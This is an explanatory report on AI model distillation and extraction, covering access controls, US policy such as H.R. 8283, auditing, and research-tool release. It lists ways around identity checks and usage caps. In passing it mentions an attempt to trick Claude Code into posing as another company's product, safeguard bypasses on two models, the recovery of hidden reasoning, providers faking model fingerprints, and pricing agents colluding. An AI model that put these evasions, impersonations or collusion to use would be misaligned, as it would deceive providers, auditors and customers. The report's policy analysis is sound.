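The law of armed conflict allows an army to seize an enemy's military equipment as war booty. The equipment then belongs to the capturing state, whose engineers may take it apart and test it. Ukraine's analysts therefore did not need permission to examine the V2U drone or publish what they found. Some kinds of property are exceptions, such as medical equipment, which has special protection.

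Capturing a device does not transfer the patents or copyrights in it. A drone may contain commercial chips and software whose makers have no part in the war and keep their rights. This matters little in practice to soldiers who study a drone to defeat it. It would matter more if their government gave a recovered model to a company that wanted to sell it, because ordinary commercial law would apply to the company.

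The right to take booty applies only in armed conflict. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea. The United States protested that the drone was a government vessel, immune from seizure under international law, and China returned it five days later. International law gave the United States grounds to demand the drone back, but returning it could not undo anything the Chinese navy had learned from it.

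## Who gets access, and on what terms

Courts can rarely undo what an observer has already learned, so owners and governments also try to control who can study an agent, though each kind of control has a fairly obvious workaround.

| Control | Access it limits | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Anonymous queries | False, bought or borrowed identities |
| Regional restrictions | Queries from some countries, or from companies based there | Proxies in permitted countries |
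| Usage caps | Number of queries from one account | More accounts |
| Tiered access for vetted users | Queries to the most capable or least restricted models | Posing as a vetted user |
| Limits on resale | Queries through cloud providers and aggregators | Unauthorised resellers |
| Terms on research tools | Ready-made software for studying agents | Rewriting the software from its published description |

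None of these controls prevents passive observation of an agent that acts in public. Eisen needed no account to work out the two booksellers' rules, and a shop can't hide its prices from rivals without hiding them from customers. The controls also don't protect a captured drone or a model that anyone can download. They matter most for commercial language models, which customers can reach only through servers run by the owner or an authorised reseller.

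### How copiers get around the controls

Anthropic refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that gets around such restrictions by relaying requests through places where access is allowed. Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Some of the resulting use would have looked ordinary, such as MiniMax's use of Claude Code for its own software development. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

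Other requests came through cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one account. Many aggregator users are honest. Rahmani and colleagues, for example, used OpenRouter to run the open models in *RevengeBench*. But the agencies say that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users, so a model's owner may not be able to tell which requests come from the same customer. An owner can contractually require authorised resellers to check their customers' identities and pass on enough information to link their requests, but it has no such contract with transfer stations.

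Usage caps would have to be very low to stop the campaigns described earlier. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer using Claude could exceed in a morning. If Anthropic had capped every account at 20 a day, Alibaba could have kept up the same pace with about 32,000 accounts instead of almost 25,000. Some accounts may have been used far more than the average, and a cap would catch those.

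Stricter identity checks make each account more expensive. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. If a check like this added $50 to the black-market price of an account, the 24,000 accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 would have cost an extra $1.2 million. That is substantial next to the $2 million to $5 million that MiniMax's answers would have cost at list prices, but probably not enough to deter a large company. An identity check on a subscription also covers only the buyer, not the colleagues who share it.

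Tiered access gives copiers a reason to pose as the people it is meant to help. They did this to exploit Anthropic's educational, security research and start-up programmes.

These controls have not stopped determined copiers. Anthropic announced tighter identity checks in February, and the Alibaba campaign, larger than the earlier three combined, began in April. Nobody knows how much more copying there would have been without the controls. As a side effect, companies barred from buying access had to use fraudulent accounts, and the links between those accounts helped Anthropic trace the companies.

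A company can also benefit from extraction without querying the original model, even if its own accounts are blocked. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written by an analyst at the Law Reform Institute, cites research on how Chinese developers pick up extracted abilities from each other's published techniques and open models.

### Sharing information between companies

A campaign spread over several providers can look small to each of them. If every provider investigates any payment card that pays for 20 or more accounts, a copier with 45 accounts on one card could avoid investigation by opening 15 at each of three providers. The providers would notice if they compared records. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommended that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare the activity they see.

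Companies can share technical indicators (such as network addresses), patterns in fraudulent accounts' behavior, and copiers' new techniques. Anthropic says it gives indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic attribute the February campaigns.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has organised some of this sharing. But Bloomberg reported in April 2026, according to Just Security, that companies were still sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Competitors who meet to discuss which customers to refuse could also use those meetings to shut out a rival or compare prices.

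The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the FTC for guidance. Its analyst expects that narrow sharing of security information would pass the usual legal test, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But cautious company lawyers will want to analyse each exchange separately, which is too slow when copiers replace banned accounts within hours. In 2014 the two agencies issued a statement that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress put similar protection into law the following year. The analyst proposes a similar agency statement and law for distillation.

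Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a firm that runs automated tests from 200 accounts, and four others act on the warning, the firm loses access to five providers instead of one. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing their evidence rather than just their conclusions, so that the others could check it against their own records. However, this would give competitors more information about their customers.

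### What the US government has done

By early December 2026 the US government had issued warnings and advice about distillation but had apparently not penalised any company for it. A White House memorandum of April 23, known as NSTM-4, promised to share information with American developers, help them build defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The department also sent a formal message to Beijing.

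The most detailed proposal for penalties is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). It would give officials 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models or supplied the fraudulent accounts used in them. The government would publish a list of attackers, and a committee would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. The president could also freeze their property.

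The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on April 22, 2026. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. Just Security noted that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. H.R. 8283 was evidently not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

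Other bills are at an earlier stage. Two House members announced the AI Cyber Defense Act in October, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define such attacks to exclude the ordinary sharing of open models. *US senators target China tech loopholes* (IANS, 2026) reports that two senators introduced four bills in August on export controls, foreign espionage and tracking China's AI capabilities.

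Pat Harrigan, one of the House bill's sponsors, told Johnson that Chinese developers could stay six to 12 months behind American ones for 5% to 10% of the spending, which would be a tenfold to twentyfold saving. Epoch AI roughly guessed that distillation reduces the computing power a company needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

The US government can add companies to the Entity List without a new law. A panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had not listed any developer of open models over distillation.

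On November 24 the United States did add Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, and six Megaspeed affiliates to its export blacklist, but over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will fight the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

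Z.AI's case suggests that a listing does not by itself stop distillation. The United States listed the company, then known as Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but the September advisory accuses it of having distilled billions of tokens by mid-2026. A listing restricts what American firms may supply to a company, but a transfer station can hide who is sending a request. Just Security's earlier article on distillation also cites evidence that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue restricted activities.

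Supporters of export controls reply that a company still needs chips to train a model on the answers it collects. Anthropic makes this argument and called for tighter controls in July 2026, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

The government can also restrict exports of a model itself. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that in June the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. This appears to be why Anthropic cut off Fable worldwide for a time. If so, a measure aimed at foreign access also took the model away from American customers.

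### Objections to the American measures

Under H.R. 8283 as introduced, a model extraction attack means querying a closed American model without authorisation in order to train or improve another model. The querying must also evade access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of service that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, including their volume, timing and concentration on particular abilities. Watching an agent in public would not count, nor would probing one without using the results to build another model.

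Even some people who support the bill's aim have criticized its reliance on terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) considers the bill a good way to pursue that aim but its definition too broad. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) explains that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and can change often. A company could therefore change what counts as an attack under federal law by editing its terms.

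Critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They worry that the public list would depend too much on what AI companies disclose, and want the government to publish a summary of the evidence behind each accusation. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

The bill's definition of "entities of concern" extends beyond China to any foreign person who attempts a model extraction attack. A European university that trained a small model on Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms, might qualify. The government would be unlikely to impose sanctions on the university, but the university's lawyers might advise against the research.

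Cloud providers object to the work of screening their customers. Freezing a Chinese developer's property could also create legal problems for American firms that have built products on its open models.

China objects to the use of the Entity List altogether. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), said the United States was stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls to contain Chinese companies. Sanctions might also provoke retaliation, and Just Security's analyst thinks China's most consequential option would be restricting exports of critical minerals, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

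Another common objection is that American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, possibly in breach of websites' terms. The analyst replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts. This answer is reasonable where there was fraud, but it is a weaker defence of H.R. 8283, which could apply even if a company only broke a provider's terms.

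### Auditors need the same access

Controls meant to stop people from copying models can also block auditors. For example, Wang and colleagues designed LIDAR, a fingerprinting method, to check up on providers, and they collected its reference data by giving each model the same few programming tasks hundreds of times. Repetitive requests about one ability are among the signs of copying, and an auditor who spread them over several accounts would look even more suspicious.

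An auditor may need several accounts, or a false name, to get an accurate result, because a provider that recognised the auditor's account could give it the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper one. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which a provider could train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. Strict identity checks make it harder to copy a model, but also harder to catch a provider that is cheating its customers.

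*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith. The paper argues that companies' own research access programmes are an inadequate substitute, partly because they are not independent of the companies' interests. Independent bodies such as universities could instead help decide who qualifies.

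Copiers would also apply for access, as they did to Anthropic's security research programme. A limit on volume could help, because auditing requires far less data than distillation. LIDAR's reference data took 270 runs per model. Even at 20 exchanges a run, that is 5,400 exchanges, less than 4% of what DeepSeek collected in the smallest of the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February. An independent body could check researchers' identities and give them capped accounts under other names, so that the provider could not single them out for better treatment. The body would also have to watch for copiers who combined many small allowances.

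This would not help every kind of safety research, since a researcher training a surrogate to look for a model's weaknesses may need far more data. H.R. 8283 exempts training that the owner permits, so foreign researchers would need permission from the company they may want to criticise. Just Security's earlier article proposes a narrow exemption from Entity List restrictions for discussions of AI safety, but discussions with a developer are no substitute for testing its model.

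A confidential audit gives a few people much deeper access and keeps what they see secret. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors should be able to examine a model's weights and its developer's documentation, because queries alone can miss serious problems. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, or through a system that runs their tests without letting anyone download the weights. Regulators can sometimes insist on access. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

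Outsiders cannot check a confidential audit, and this is its main weakness. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and everyone who sees the weights could leak them. An audit also only shows what the model was like when it was examined, so a customer who wants to know which model is answering today still needs a test like LIDAR.

### Agents that can inspect one another

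Secrecy can also prevent agents from cooperating. Suppose two delivery firms' agents could exchange traffic reports. If both report honestly, each gains 3 points. If only one lies, it gains 5 and the honest agent gets nothing. If both lie, each gains 1. Each agent gains more by lying whatever the other does, so both lie and get 1 point instead of 3.

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) shows how this changes if the programs can read each other's code. Each firm could submit a program that reports honestly if the other program is identical to itself and lies otherwise. Both then report honestly and gain 3. A firm that switched to a different program would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

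Requiring identical code is fragile, because one extra comment in either program would end the cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues instead study programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate. This works for short logical programs, but nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will do. A firm would also have to show that it was running the code it had opened for inspection.

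Full openness has risks too. A purchasing agent that revealed its system prompt might disclose the highest price it would pay. If two shops' pricing agents could read each other's code, they might cooperate to keep prices high, which would harm customers.

It may be better to reveal only the commitment that matters. A confidential auditor could certify that a delivery agent never sends false traffic reports and disclose nothing else about it. For an agent built on a language model, the auditor might be able to certify only that the harness checks each report against the vehicle's sensors before sending it, which would be a narrower but more reliable promise than general honesty.

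### Releasing research tools

Rahmani and colleagues took two precautions when releasing *RevengeBench*, a benchmark for studying agents. They used only synthetic targets and attached release terms that discourage adversarial use. Synthetic targets keep company secrets out of the benchmark, but they make its results less informative about real agents, because real agents might adapt or hide their strategy.

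The release terms would be very hard to enforce. Someone can use the software to study a rival's agent in private, and even the rival may see nothing unusual. The researchers would have to discover the misuse and then be willing to sue.

A user could also avoid the terms by writing new software. The paper includes full pseudocode for the method, and copyright protects a program's text but not the procedure it carries out. Today's coding agents could probably implement it quickly. The terms are most likely to influence large companies whose lawyers review software licences, and least likely to influence criminal groups.

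Leaving out the pseudocode would have made misuse slightly harder, but it would also have made the results harder for other researchers to check. The basic idea is to compare a program's moves with the target's and revise the program where they differ, which is simple enough to reconstruct from a summary.

Delaying publication helps when somebody can fix the problem in the meantime. Panfilov and colleagues told three companies how outsiders could recover their models' hidden reasoning, and the attacks stopped working. An agent whose strategy shows in its behaviour can't be fixed in a similar way. Bordeebook could have changed its pricing multiplier after Eisen published it, but anyone who watched the new prices for a few days could have worked out the new multiplier.
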